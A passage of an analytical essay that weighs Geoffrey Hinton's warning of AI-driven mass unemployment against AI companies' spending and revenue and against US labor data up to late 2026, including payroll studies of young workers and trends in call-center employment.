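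Karger and colleagues find that experts disagree about the long run mostly because they have different beliefs about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they differ on how fast AI will improve. So economists who accept Hinton's expectations about the technology might still reject his forecast about jobs. Many survey respondents expected firms to take decades to adopt AI fully, as they did with electricity.

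Economists do take the risk seriously. HCAMag's *More than 200 economists call for urgent AI workforce policies* reports that Acemoglu, Paul Krugman and Ben Bernanke signed a statement in which they warn of large-scale job displacement but also see a chance of major gains in living standards. They could sign it without agreeing with Hinton that displaced workers will have no other jobs.

### The condition on which Hinton and the economists divide

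In an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, Tawil contrasts people who expect AI to create many jobs centered on human contact with people who fear it will do whole sequences of tasks. The wage ceiling in Restrepo's model makes this difference more precise. Displaced workers can find other jobs as long as there are enough tasks for which AI would cost more than the lowest wage that people will accept and the law allows. The cost of AI includes computing power, energy and any robot it needs.

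Hinton thinks that condition will fail once AI is as capable as people. Economists who expect new work to replace the old think the condition will keep holding, either because AI will still be unable to do some tasks or because using it for every task will be too expensive. Hinton has a reasonable case that AI will eventually be able to do nearly everything. He has said much less about why AI would be cheaper than people for every task when every firm and government would also want computing power for other uses.

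Suppose a care worker needs at least $15 an hour and a robot can do the job equally well. If the robot costs $30 an hour, a care home will hire the worker. If it costs $5, the home will hire the worker only if residents or their families will pay at least $10 an hour more for a person. If they won't, the worker, like everyone else AI has displaced, will have to find another task for which AI is expensive.

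## Whether AI investment can pay off without replacing workers

AI companies have to earn back what they spend on data centers and chips. Hinton thinks they can do so only if their products do work that employers now pay people to do. Ma reports that when Bloomberg asked Hinton in October 2025 whether the industry's investments could pay off without destroying jobs, he replied, "I believe that it can't."

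At Georgetown less than three weeks later, he called cheap replacements for workers one main source of money among others. Between them, the two remarks contain three claims, which need different evidence:

1. AI companies intend to replace workers.
2. Replacing workers will bring in a large share of their revenue.
3. No other source of revenue would be enough.

There is good evidence that some companies intend to make money by replacing workers, but outsiders can't easily measure how much of their revenue comes from doing so. The claim that companies can recoup their investment only by replacing workers is doubtful for the trillion dollars Hinton mentioned, but it becomes more plausible as they spend more.

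### How much the companies spend

Capital expenditure is money spent on lasting equipment, here mainly data centers and chips. Around the time of Hinton's interview, Bloomberg put the capital expenditure of Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon and Meta at $360 billion for that fiscal year and $420 billion for the next. They have gone far beyond that. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, 84% more than a year earlier. The companies also raised their forecasts for the whole of 2026 as the year went on:

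| | Forecast in January 2026 | Forecast in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | At least $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | Over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

At this rate the four companies would spend Hinton's trillion dollars in about 16 months, and Fitzgerald thinks they are likely to spend that much in 2027 alone. Not all of this spending is for AI. About a third of Amazon's third-quarter spending went outside its cloud business, which rents out computing power.

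Until recently the four could easily pay for all this from their earnings. Their free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital expenditure, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the following year, and in the third quarter Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more than they took in. Microsoft did better, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft's Cloud Growth, Cash Flow Offer Respite from AI Spending Fears* (2026) treats the company's strong cash flow and cloud forecast as fresh evidence that its AI spending is paying off. But cloud sales can overstate what AI is worth to its final users, because some of the biggest cloud customers are AI companies paying with their investors' money.

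### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn, and from whom

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). That was about 50% more than in the second quarter. But *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) puts the operating loss at over $10.9 billion, so OpenAI spent more than two dollars for every dollar it took in. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) cites a Financial Times figure of $13.5 billion for the quarterly loss. The $10.9 billion figure is adjusted and probably leaves out stock given to employees.

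In November 2025 the bank HSBC estimated that OpenAI might need more than $207 billion to support its growth and would not make a profit before 2030. OpenAI's own projections now look worse, adding up to about $278 billion of negative cash flow from 2026 through 2030, according to *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap* (Blake, 2026). OpenAI burned $8.5 billion in 2025, and *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (The Information, 2026) reports that it is on track to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027.

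Anthropic is much closer to covering its costs. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that its revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 13.5 times that of a year earlier. Its $80.7 billion net loss was mostly an accounting charge for the rise in value of notes that investors can convert into stock. Anthropic lost $693 million on its ordinary business. Excluding stock given to employees and some charitable gifts, it made $1.6 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, slightly more than in the whole first half. Since Anthropic rents much of its computing power, its customers are already paying for part of the cloud companies' data centers.

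Most of this money comes from businesses. OpenAI's president said in November that companies now account for most of its sales, and Landymore writes that Anthropic won its corporate customers with coding tools. Advertising is still a small source of revenue. In August, OpenAI said that its ads were earning money at an annual rate of $1 billion, about 2% of its total. Sacra reports that customers outside Anthropic's top five generated 79% of its third-quarter revenue, so the top five paid an average of about $700 million each.

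A person who pays $20 a month is almost certainly buying a tool, not replacing an employee. Business contracts are harder to interpret because Anthropic would record the same revenue in either case. For $2 million a year, a company could buy AI that does the work of 40 people at $50,000 each, or give 10,000 employees a tool that costs $200 a year.

### What a trillion dollars of spending requires

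Suppose companies spend $1 trillion on data centers and chips that stay useful for five years. Spread evenly over that time, the cost is $200 billion a year. If running costs such as electricity and salaries take half of revenue, customers must pay $400 billion a year before investors earn any return.

AI companies could collect $400 billion a year by selling AI that replaces 8 million workers, at $50,000 a year for each. An employer whose workers each cost $70,000 a year in pay and benefits would save $20,000 per job. AI companies could collect the same amount by charging $2,500 a year for each of 160 million workers who keep their jobs, roughly everyone employed in the United States. For a worker who costs $70,000, the tool would pay for itself if it saved 3.6% of working time, or just under an hour and a half in a 40-hour week.

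Selling tools could therefore be enough, contrary to what Hinton told Bloomberg, but it would not be easy. Even $2,500 a year is about ten times what a $20-a-month subscription costs. The 160 million also include cooks and roofers, who may have little use for the tool. If only 60 million people used it, it would have to cost about $6,700 a year and save each of them nearly four hours a week.

AI investment could pay off with fewer buyers if AI replaced workers, but the AI would have to do whole jobs without supervision. Replacement would affect about 5% of American jobs. If none of those workers found other work, unemployment would rise from around 4% to around 9%. That would be as bad as a severe recession, though Hinton never said whether he would call it massive.

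Some of the $400 billion could also come from other companies' sales. Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* reports that software stocks fell to a third below their peak as investors feared that AI would undermine the companies' business. The listed American technology sector takes in somewhat less than $2.5 trillion a year, judging by a comparison in The Next Web's *Anthropic is expected to pitch investors a $30tn market opportunity*. AI companies could reach $400 billion by winning about a sixth of that, although the companies that lost the sales would probably lay off some staff. People may also buy software that was previously too expensive to write, and Noahpinion's *How much more software do we really need?* answers the question in its title with "Probably a lot".

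But a company that buys AI tools for its workers may still end up employing fewer people. If AI saves 3.6% of everyone's time and employers have no use for the extra output, they can do the same work with 5.7 million fewer people. That isn't far from the 8 million jobs lost if they buy AI to replace workers. Unemployment therefore depends less on how AI companies earn their money than Hinton's remark implies. It depends at least as much on the demand for what employers produce.

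The result also depends on how long the equipment lasts and how much the companies keep spending. In the third quarter, about 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years. The rest went to data centers, which it expects to last between seven and 40 years. The second and third rows of the table use that split, with a 20-year life for the data centers. The table keeps the assumption that half of revenue remains after running costs.

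| Assumptions | Revenue needed each year | Jobs' work, at $50,000 each | Or price per worker, if 160 million pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion over five years | $400 billion | 8 million | $2,500 |
| Servers last six years | $250 billion | 5 million | $1,600 |
| Servers last only three years | $470 billion | 9 million | $2,900 |
| Five years, and investors earn 10% a year | $530 billion | 11 million | $3,300 |
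| $1 trillion spent every year, each over five years | $2 trillion | 40 million | $12,500 |

The last row is the closest to what Fitzgerald expects from 2027, if the companies keep it up. It also matches an estimate by the consulting firm Bain, reported by Fortune (2026), that AI will need $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030 to justify the spending on computing. Few employers would pay $12,500 a year for a tool for every cook and roofer. But AI companies sell worldwide, and the United States produces only about 27% of world output. If Americans paid in that proportion, their share would be $540 billion, or about $3,400 per worker, which is still conceivable without mass replacement.

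Investors expect much more than to get their money back. In *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!*, finance professor Damodaran (2026) calculates what AI companies would have to earn to justify their market values. At a value of $2 trillion, Anthropic alone would need about $1.2 trillion in annual revenue in ten years. At a combined value of $5 trillion, the industry would need $5 trillion a year. That would take 2 billion workers paying $2,500 each, or AI doing the work of 100 million jobs that pay $50,000. Many of the world's workers earn too little for anyone to spend $2,500 a year on software for them, so Hinton's claim is much stronger at these valuations. Damodaran also notes that the best cases for AI companies involve significant job losses, including in well-paid work.

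### What companies and investors say about wages

Anthropic was preparing to tell investors in 2026 that its "total addressable market", the revenue it would have if it made every possible sale, was worth more than $30 trillion a year, the Wall Street Journal reported. The company reportedly based this figure on all the work that AI models could complete, not on what customers spend on software (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic wants investors to believe its ‘total addressable market’*). Alex Brunicki, an investor at Backed VC, told Nolan that for products like Claude the market is "essentially the labor market for that work output". Musk's SpaceX similarly estimated its market at $28.5 trillion. *Portents Of Doom* (2026), a skeptical blog post, notes that business uses of AI made up $22.7 trillion of that estimate, an amount equal to about 70% of American economic output.

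These pitches are good evidence that AI companies want investors to compare their sales with the world's wages, but poor evidence of how many wages the companies will replace. In 2019 Uber claimed a $6 trillion market by counting every mile people travel in their own cars and on public transport, but most people still drive themselves or take the bus. Damodaran calls SpaceX's AI figure "fiction". Anthropic's reported goal is much smaller, at close to $200 billion in annual sales by the end of the decade. That is less than 1% of $30 trillion, and Anthropic could reach it by charging 160 million workers $1,250 a year each.

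Anthropic has also published scenarios in which AI replaces few people. In one, Nolan (2026) reports, AI is a helper whose effect on the economy is about as large as the internet's. In another, it can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, mostly on its own. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), says the company must balance shareholders' financial interests with those of people "materially affected by our conduct". Those people would seem to include workers who lose their jobs to Claude, but a duty to balance their interests still leaves the directors free to sell it.

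Mowshowitz, who went through the prospectus in detail, thinks the core of Anthropic's plan is to use AI to improve AI, because the company expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. If so, Anthropic most wants to automate the work of its own researchers, and cheaper call centers would be a by-product.

Other executives reject the idea that AI will replace most workers. Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse* reports that Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box, expects the "last mile" of human labor to resist automation, and that Google's James Manyika explained why a task is much easier to automate than a job. The position of Amazon's Andy Jassy is less clear. In June 2025 he told staff that efficiency gains from AI would shrink the corporate workforce, but when Amazon announced 14,000 layoffs that October, he said the reason was "culture" and not AI.

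Both statements could be true, since a company can expect AI to reduce its workforce later and dismiss people now for other reasons. But executives have a motive to promise investors savings on wages and to play down those savings to employees. Nvidia and the cloud companies get paid whether or not AI replaces their customers' workers.

### How the companies could lose the bet

Demand for AI may fall short. OpenAI's annualized revenue (its current monthly sales multiplied by 12) was about $50 billion at the end of September 2026 and no higher two months later, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Nolan wrote in September that business spending on AI was falling. Bain expected the industry's revenue to be $800 billion short of the $2 trillion it would need.

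The companies have meanwhile promised to pay for computing power far into the future. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, reported in September that Anthropic had committed to spending $518 billion, most of which it could not cancel. A month later Mowshowitz put the total at about $800 billion, or 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Oracle, which builds data centers for AI companies, has signed leases of 15 to 19 years, while its customers' contracts often run for five.

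AI companies might also be unable to charge enough to make a profit, even if their products work. Fortune reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are reducing the price of using AI by 30% to 50% a year. If the price of one job's work starts at $50,000 and falls by 40% a year, it reaches $10,800 after three years. AI companies would then have to sell the work of 37 million jobs to take in $400 billion, up from 8 million at the original price. Employers would keep most of the savings. AI could therefore displace millions of workers, as Hinton warns, and still lose money for its investors.

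*Portents Of Doom* makes nearly the opposite complaint, that AI companies created artificial demand by selling below cost and can no longer afford to. If this is right, prices will have to rise, and some workers who seemed more expensive than AI will turn out to be cheaper. OpenAI's losses fit this account better than Anthropic's results do.

The data centers would still exist after a crash. New owners who bought them for a fifth of what they cost would need only $80 billion a year in revenue, instead of $400 billion, and could sell AI very cheaply. In the meantime, many people might lose their jobs for a reason unrelated to what AI can do. Damodaran cites an estimate that AI investment accounted for about 1 percentage point of the American economy's 2.5% growth in 2024 and 2025. If companies suddenly stopped building, construction workers and chip designers would be among the first affected.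 Scherer thinks this is the larger danger to jobs.

### Whether people without wages could buy the products

Hinton's remark that there will be "nobody to buy their products" suggests that replacing workers might also fail as a business plan. How serious this problem is depends on how many people lose their pay.

Suppose employers replace 8 million workers who cost $70,000 each, and none of them finds another job or receives benefits. The $560 billion they used to earn goes instead to AI companies, their suppliers and the employers' shareholders, who will probably spend less of it. If the workers would have spent 90% and the new recipients spend 50%, total spending falls by $224 billion, or about 0.7% of the American economy. A central bank could probably make up for that by lowering interest rates. If employers replace 100 million workers, the same calculation gives a fall of $2.8 trillion,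 or almost 9%, even before shops and restaurants that have lost customers start dismissing people.

So the investment could pay for itself, at least on the assumptions for a single trillion dollars, long before the loss of customers became a serious problem. The problem would be severe if AI companies replaced as many workers as may be needed to justify their market values. Several of the biggest investors would be badly exposed, because Amazon sells to shoppers, and Alphabet and Meta sell advertising to companies that want to reach shoppers and have little use for reaching people without jobs.

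"Nobody" is still an exaggeration, because the owners would have more to spend than before. An economy could keep growing by making expensive things for them and building more data centers, while companies that sell cheap clothes went out of business. The podcast Clearer Thinking raises this possibility in an episode on automation, through the question of who an economy is producing for if it can make more than ordinary people can afford.

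Some people have tried to protect themselves by buying shares in AI companies. When Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, the investor Paul Kedrosky told Kennedy that buyers saw a last chance to make money before something worse happened, perhaps to their own jobs. The shares should rise if AI replaces a great many workers, but few people can buy enough of them. For $10,000 of stock to replace a year's pay of $80,000, its value would have to rise eightfold. Anthropic was already worth more than $2 trillion, so it would then be worth about half of what the United States produces in a year.

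## What employment data show up to December 2026

The US unemployment rate fell from 4.5% in November 2025, when Hinton spoke at Georgetown, to 4.0% in November 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), published on December 4, also puts unemployment among graduates aged 25 and over at 2.4%, down from 2.9%. So far, there is no sign of mass unemployment. Any harm AI is doing to employment must be small, or fall mostly on people who are not counted as unemployed.

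Unemployment among young graduates is higher than it was in 2019. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated that about 5.7% of graduates aged 22 to 27 were unemployed in the last quarter of 2025. The rate was 5.2% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026). That is only slightly below the 5.3% of a year earlier and well above the 3.6% of March 2019.

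| | Late 2025 | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4.5% | 4.0% |
| Unemployment rate, graduates aged 25 and over | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| Unemployment rate, graduates aged 22 to 27 | 5.7% | 5.2% |
| Graduates aged 22 to 27 in jobs that don't usually require a degree | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| People with a job | 163.8 million | 163.6 million |
| Participation rate | 62.5% | 61.8% |

### Why unemployment fell although fewer people had jobs

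Over the year, the number of people with jobs fell by about 120,000 while the adult population grew by 1.2 million. The unemployment rate fell anyway because a million fewer people were working or looking for work. Erik Hurst had warned that past displacement of workers appeared in participation rates, not unemployment rates.

But AI is probably not the main reason people left the labor force. Most of the fall in participation had happened by January 2026, and the rate has barely changed since, although AI kept improving. Many Americans are also reaching retirement age.

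Even on pessimistic assumptions, adding back the people missing from the labor force because of falling participation doesn't produce mass unemployment. If participation had stayed at its November 2025 level, the labor force would have had about 1.8 million more people a year later. Counting all of them as unemployed would raise the unemployment rate to 5.0%. Counting instead the 5.5 million people outside the labor force who told the bureau they wanted a job would raise it to 7.0%, but only 1.5 million of them were available for work and had looked for it in the past year.

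U.S. employers are adding few jobs. They cut 6,000 in November 2026, after adding an average of 67,000 a month over the previous year. Health care, where Hinton expects demand to keep up with productivity, accounted for nearly half of that average. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the slowdown to high interest rates and inflation. Global News' *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike* (2026) reports that economists found it hard to reconcile the lost jobs with falling unemployment. The jobs figure comes from a survey of employers and the unemployment rate from a survey of households, so the two can conflict for a month or two without either being badly wrong.

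### Young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI

The best-known evidence that AI is already reducing employment comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), of Stanford University, use data from ADP, which handles pay for more than 26 million Americans. They follow a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, these firms had 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. They rank occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with or take over, and divide them into five groups, from least to most exposed.

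The ranking relies partly on ratings by GPT-4, much as the estimate by Sanders's staff relied on GPT-4.1. But the Stanford researchers use the ratings only to sort occupations, and take their job numbers from real payrolls.

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than it would have been if it had grown as fast as in the other three.

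Employment of older workers, aged 35 to 49, grew by about 10% in the two most exposed groups of occupations. This makes some other explanations less likely. A slump in demand for accounting, for example, should hurt 45-year-old accountants as well as 23-year-olds.

The researchers found that firms had hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. After 2022, young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in occupations highly exposed to AI as elsewhere. Base pay changed little.

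The researchers also used Anthropic's records of what people ask its Claude models to do, which separate requests to do a task from requests for help with one. Young workers' employment fell mainly in occupations where people mostly had Claude do the task, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly asked for help. This matches the economists' distinction between replacement and augmentation, and it is the study's best evidence that AI is part of the cause of the fall.

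The gap has widened, but by less than the published estimates have risen. The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported a 13% relative decline. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) reported 16% in a revision dated November 13, five days before the Georgetown event. Both estimates adjust for shocks to particular firms, and the 19% does not. Measured the same way as the 19%, the gap was 15% in July 2025, so it grew by four percentage points in 11 months.

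Even a 19% gap makes little difference to total employment. In November 2022, 57 of every 100 people aged 22 to 25 in the sample worked in exposed occupations. The gap amounts to about 12 jobs for every 100 young workers. Fewer than one worker in ten is that young, so this is less than 1.2% of all jobs in the sample. The researchers titled their summary of the August 2026 revision *No Widespread Displacement*. They found that employment across all ages had still grown by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with 6% overall.

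### Whether the gap exists outside ADP's records

The study's chief weakness is that the gap is much smaller in the American Community Survey, a large national household survey by the Census Bureau with data available up to 2024. In that survey, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 2.2% relative to the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024, though the margin of error includes a slight rise. The payroll data show a 13.2% relative fall over the same period.

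The payroll sample overrepresents large firms and people in exposed occupations. If small new companies hired some of the young people whom large ones turned away, the payroll data would not show it. So the 19% figure does not necessarily apply to all young Americans in exposed jobs.

Other studies have reached mixed results. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that the new graduates most exposed to AI were 5 percentage points less likely to have a job at first, and earned 13% less, partly because they took work in lower-paying industries. Atkinson and Yamco of the Dallas Fed also found, in *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (2026), that employment in exposed occupations had fallen only among younger workers, and concluded that AI had affected total unemployment only slightly.

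*Has AI Widened Employment Gaps?* (Hernæs and Kostøl, 2026) used records of every private-sector job in Norway up to February 2026 and found almost no gap between the occupations most and least exposed to AI. Norwegian firms can buy the same AI models as American firms, so this is some evidence that the American gap has causes other than AI, though Norwegian employers may be using AI differently.

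In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for an effect of AI on unemployment in the summer of 2026. Graduates usually enter the job market in June, July and August, when their unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. Fairlie and Wu compared graduates aged 22 to 25 with those of the previous four summers, with older graduates and with young people who had no degree, and found no significant rise in unemployment. Counting people who wanted a job but were not searching added nearly two points to the rate but did not change the result.

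The study's main weakness is its small sample. If a survey reaches 1,500 recent graduates each summer and 8% of them are unemployed, chance alone could make the rate differ by almost two points from one summer to the next. A real increase of one point would matter a great deal to the graduates but could easily go unnoticed. The study would also miss graduates who settle for work in a café, because they count as employed.

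### Interest rates, remote work and other possible causes

Firms might hire fewer beginners for reasons other than AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested three of these reasons by adjusting for them when comparing the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed. If one of them explained the gap between the two groups, adjusting for it should make the gap disappear.

| What the researchers adjusted for | Employment gap, ages 22 to 25 |
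|---|---|
| Nothing | 18% |
| How sensitive the occupation is to interest rates | 18% |
| How much of the work people can do from home | 15% |
| How many workers in the occupation have degrees | 9% |
| All three | 8% |

The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. When borrowing costs more, firms put off expanding, and they can easily postpone hiring beginners. But the occupations that suffer most from high rates, such as construction, tend to be the least exposed to AI, so adjusting for rates makes no difference. The adjustment could miss software firms that expanded when rates were low, because it uses a measure that is based on rate changes before 2020 and mostly captures industries that make goods.

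Firms also hired heavily during the pandemic and may have needed fewer people afterwards. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed ones up to mid-2020, and has fallen about 30 points since. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise, returning the two groups to their pre-pandemic positions by late 2022. If firms had only been correcting their overhiring, the decline should have ended then, but it continued for another three and a half years.

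Remote work is a more serious rival explanation. New York Fed economist Natalia Emanuel argues that managers find it harder to train people they rarely meet, so firms that work remotely avoid hiring beginners, CBS News reports. Unemployment among graduates under 29 averaged 3.1% in the three years before the pandemic and 3.7% between 2022 and 2025, and remote work explains 64% of the rise, according to The Daily Upside. That would leave only about 0.2 percentage points for AI and all other causes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a much smaller role for remote work, but they study employment in jobs exposed to AI up to June 2026, not unemployment up to 2025. Both results could be right if remote work caused most of the harm at first and AI has caused more of it recently.

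Adjusting for education reduces the gap most, but it is also the hardest adjustment to interpret. Exposed occupations employ many graduates. If something other than AI has hurt graduates, such as the loss of schooling during the pandemic, the adjustment is right and the gap is about 9%. But language models are best at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks, so education may be the reason AI affects these jobs. In that case, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. With all three adjustments, the estimate is consistent with anything from a 19% loss to a 3% gain.

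The problem may also extend beyond jobs exposed to AI. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that hiring is weak across all industries. The information sector, where many people expect AI to do the most damage, employs only 2.3% of young graduates. According to All4Ed (2026), Cleveland Fed economists found that for decades young graduates have been taking longer to find jobs.

These causes can operate together. AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some occupations. The evidence is that the gap is largest where people use AI to do tasks outright, and that it kept growing after interest rates stabilized. But AI may explain half of the gap or less.

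### Exposed workers of all ages

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, sees no significant effect of AI on the US labor market. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an essay McCrory published in July 2026. McCrory found that people whose jobs include many tasks that Claude automates had fared no worse on unemployment than people whose jobs include few such tasks. He also noted that there were about as many job openings as unemployed people.

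McCrory's result contradicts the Stanford study less than it seems to. Official surveys classify unemployed people by the occupation of their last job. A graduate who has never been hired as a programmer is therefore not counted as an unemployed programmer, and a bookkeeper who now works as a cashier is counted as an employed cashier. McCrory's comparison would reveal mass layoffs in exposed occupations, but it is a poor way to find people whom employers never hired. He works for a company that sells AI, though his conclusion contradicts the best-known warning by its chief executive.

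Researchers at the Yale Budget Lab track how quickly the mix of occupations is changing and compare it with the years after computers and the internet arrived. If AI were eliminating whole occupations, the mix should be changing unusually fast. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite the lab's 2025 work as consistent with their conclusion that jobs exposed to AI have not declined broadly. The method's main weakness is that the mix stays the same if firms replace a junior analyst with a senior one, or if all occupations shrink at the same rate.

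The largest estimate of missing jobs, 1.5 million, comes from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US, a group that former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the two organizations projected white-collar employment to the present from its growth between 2005 and 2019. On that trend, the United States would have about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, but it has 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs.

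The researchers write that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place." In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026. The share hardly changed in the economy as a whole. These figures fit the payroll data well, but postings are only a rough guide to hiring because firms can advertise jobs they never fill.

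The 1.5 million gap depends heavily on the assumption that white-collar jobs would have kept growing at their old pace. If normal growth had slowed by just 0.2 percentage points a year since 2019, almost a third of the gap would disappear. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain some of it. The fall of 700,000 is more reliable because it doesn't depend on a trend, but it could have the same causes.

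### Call centers

Call centers, Hinton's example, are a better test of his warning than most workplaces because AI can already handle many customers' questions. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that global call center employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots.

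Employment fell by 5.3% in almost three years, or less than 2% a year, which is slow for an occupation that many people expected AI to eliminate. But the industry had been growing for more than a decade, so the 5.3% figure understates the change. If employment would otherwise have grown by 3% a year, it is now about 13% lower than it would have been.

Call centers can shrink at this pace without dismissing anyone. If 33 of every 100 agents leave each year, as they might in a job with low pay and angry callers, a manager who wants 2% fewer agents can hire 31 replacements instead of 33. Two people who would have been hired then have to look for work elsewhere.

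In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who leave their jobs find other work in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. Hinton's claim that displaced workers will have no other jobs to go to does not yet apply to them. But AI may also learn to do many of their new jobs, so some of them could be displaced again. Not all of them left because of AI, since workers in these jobs have always left for other work.

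The Philippines, where companies around the world send much of their customer service work, has not followed the global trend. The Straits Times reported in *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) that the country's outsourcing industry added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to its trade association. The association has an interest in making the industry look healthy, and its figure covers back-office work such as accounting as well as calls.

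Still, call center employment can grow in the Philippines while it falls worldwide. An AI system that did an agent's work for $8 an hour would be cheaper than an American agent at $20 but not a Filipino agent at $4. A company might also use AI for simple questions and send the rest to Manila, and the American agent would lose the job either way. Hinton cited call centers because he thinks AI can undercut even cheap workers, but it seems to have started with more expensive ones.

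### How widely employers use AI, and how many workers it has displaced

AI may have had a small effect on jobs partly because many employers hardly use it. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. The count treats a bakery with four employees the same as a bank with 40,000, so it is a poor measure of how many people work with AI.

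Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) reports that 53% of workers said they used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, but only 16% used it every day. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported that AI had any effect on their operating profit, a share no higher than before. The other companies had probably not replaced a large part of their staff with AI, since they would have noticed the savings.

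Because firms still make little use of AI, the employment data are easier to reconcile with both sides of the argument. Many economists expect adoption to take decades, and Hinton can argue that displacement has barely begun. The data would be stronger evidence against him if firms had already adopted AI throughout their business and still employed as many people as before.

Companies' explanations for their layoffs are poor evidence, because blaming AI makes a chief executive sound more modern than admitting to overhiring. Fairlie and Wu quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who says that until December 2025 AI was not good enough to do the jobs firms were cutting. Andreessen invests in AI companies and has reason to defend them, but others have made the same complaint, including Scherer, a critic of Sanders.

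*AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports on a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, about 6% said they had found a job that did not exist before AI, and 9% credited AI with a promotion or other advancement. The 3% is fewer than 40 people. The same share of all employed Americans would be about 5 million people, spread over more than three years. But workers often don't know why an employer dismissed them, and the survey didn't cover jobs they had applied for and never got.

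Layoffs may still play some part. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study in which Hyman and others found suggestive evidence that California employers have laid off graduates in AI-exposed work at higher rates.

### How hiring can fall while unemployment stays low

If employers stop hiring beginners, one might expect unemployment to rise. It need not, because the unemployment rate depends on how often people lose or leave jobs as well as on how quickly they find them. When the two are in balance, and leaving aside people who enter or leave the labor force,

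unemployment rate = *s* ÷ (*s* + *f*)

where *s* is the share of workers who become unemployed each month and *f* is the share of unemployed people who find a job. If *s* is 1.2% and *f* is 28.8%, the unemployment rate is 4%. Now suppose both fall by a quarter, to 0.9% and 21.6%. The rate is still 4%, but the average search for a job takes 4.6 months instead of 3.5.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that both hiring and departures in the United States have fallen since 2022, for all ages and in jobs both exposed and unexposed to AI. In November 2026, 28% of unemployed people had been looking for work for at least 27 weeks, and the number unemployed for less than five weeks was 623,000 lower than a year earlier. Such a market suits people who already have a job but is hard on graduates, who have to find one.

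Many of the people whom firms don't hire also find something else to do. A graduate who wanted to be a financial analyst may manage a shop, return to university or stop looking for work, none of which counts as unemployment. If all 1.5 million missing white-collar workers were among the 6.9 million unemployed, the unemployment rate without them would be about 3.1%, lower than at any time since the early 1950s. It is much more likely that most of them took other jobs. Economists have long said that displaced workers do this, but the 13% loss of earnings in the Census Bureau paper suggests that those jobs can be considerably worse.

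### How large an effect could still be hidden

The data show that AI has not yet caused mass unemployment in the United States. Over 8 million more people would have to be out of work and looking for a job for the unemployment rate to reach 9%, as it might in a severe recession. No survey or payroll record shows anything close to that, even after a plausible correction for people who have stopped looking.

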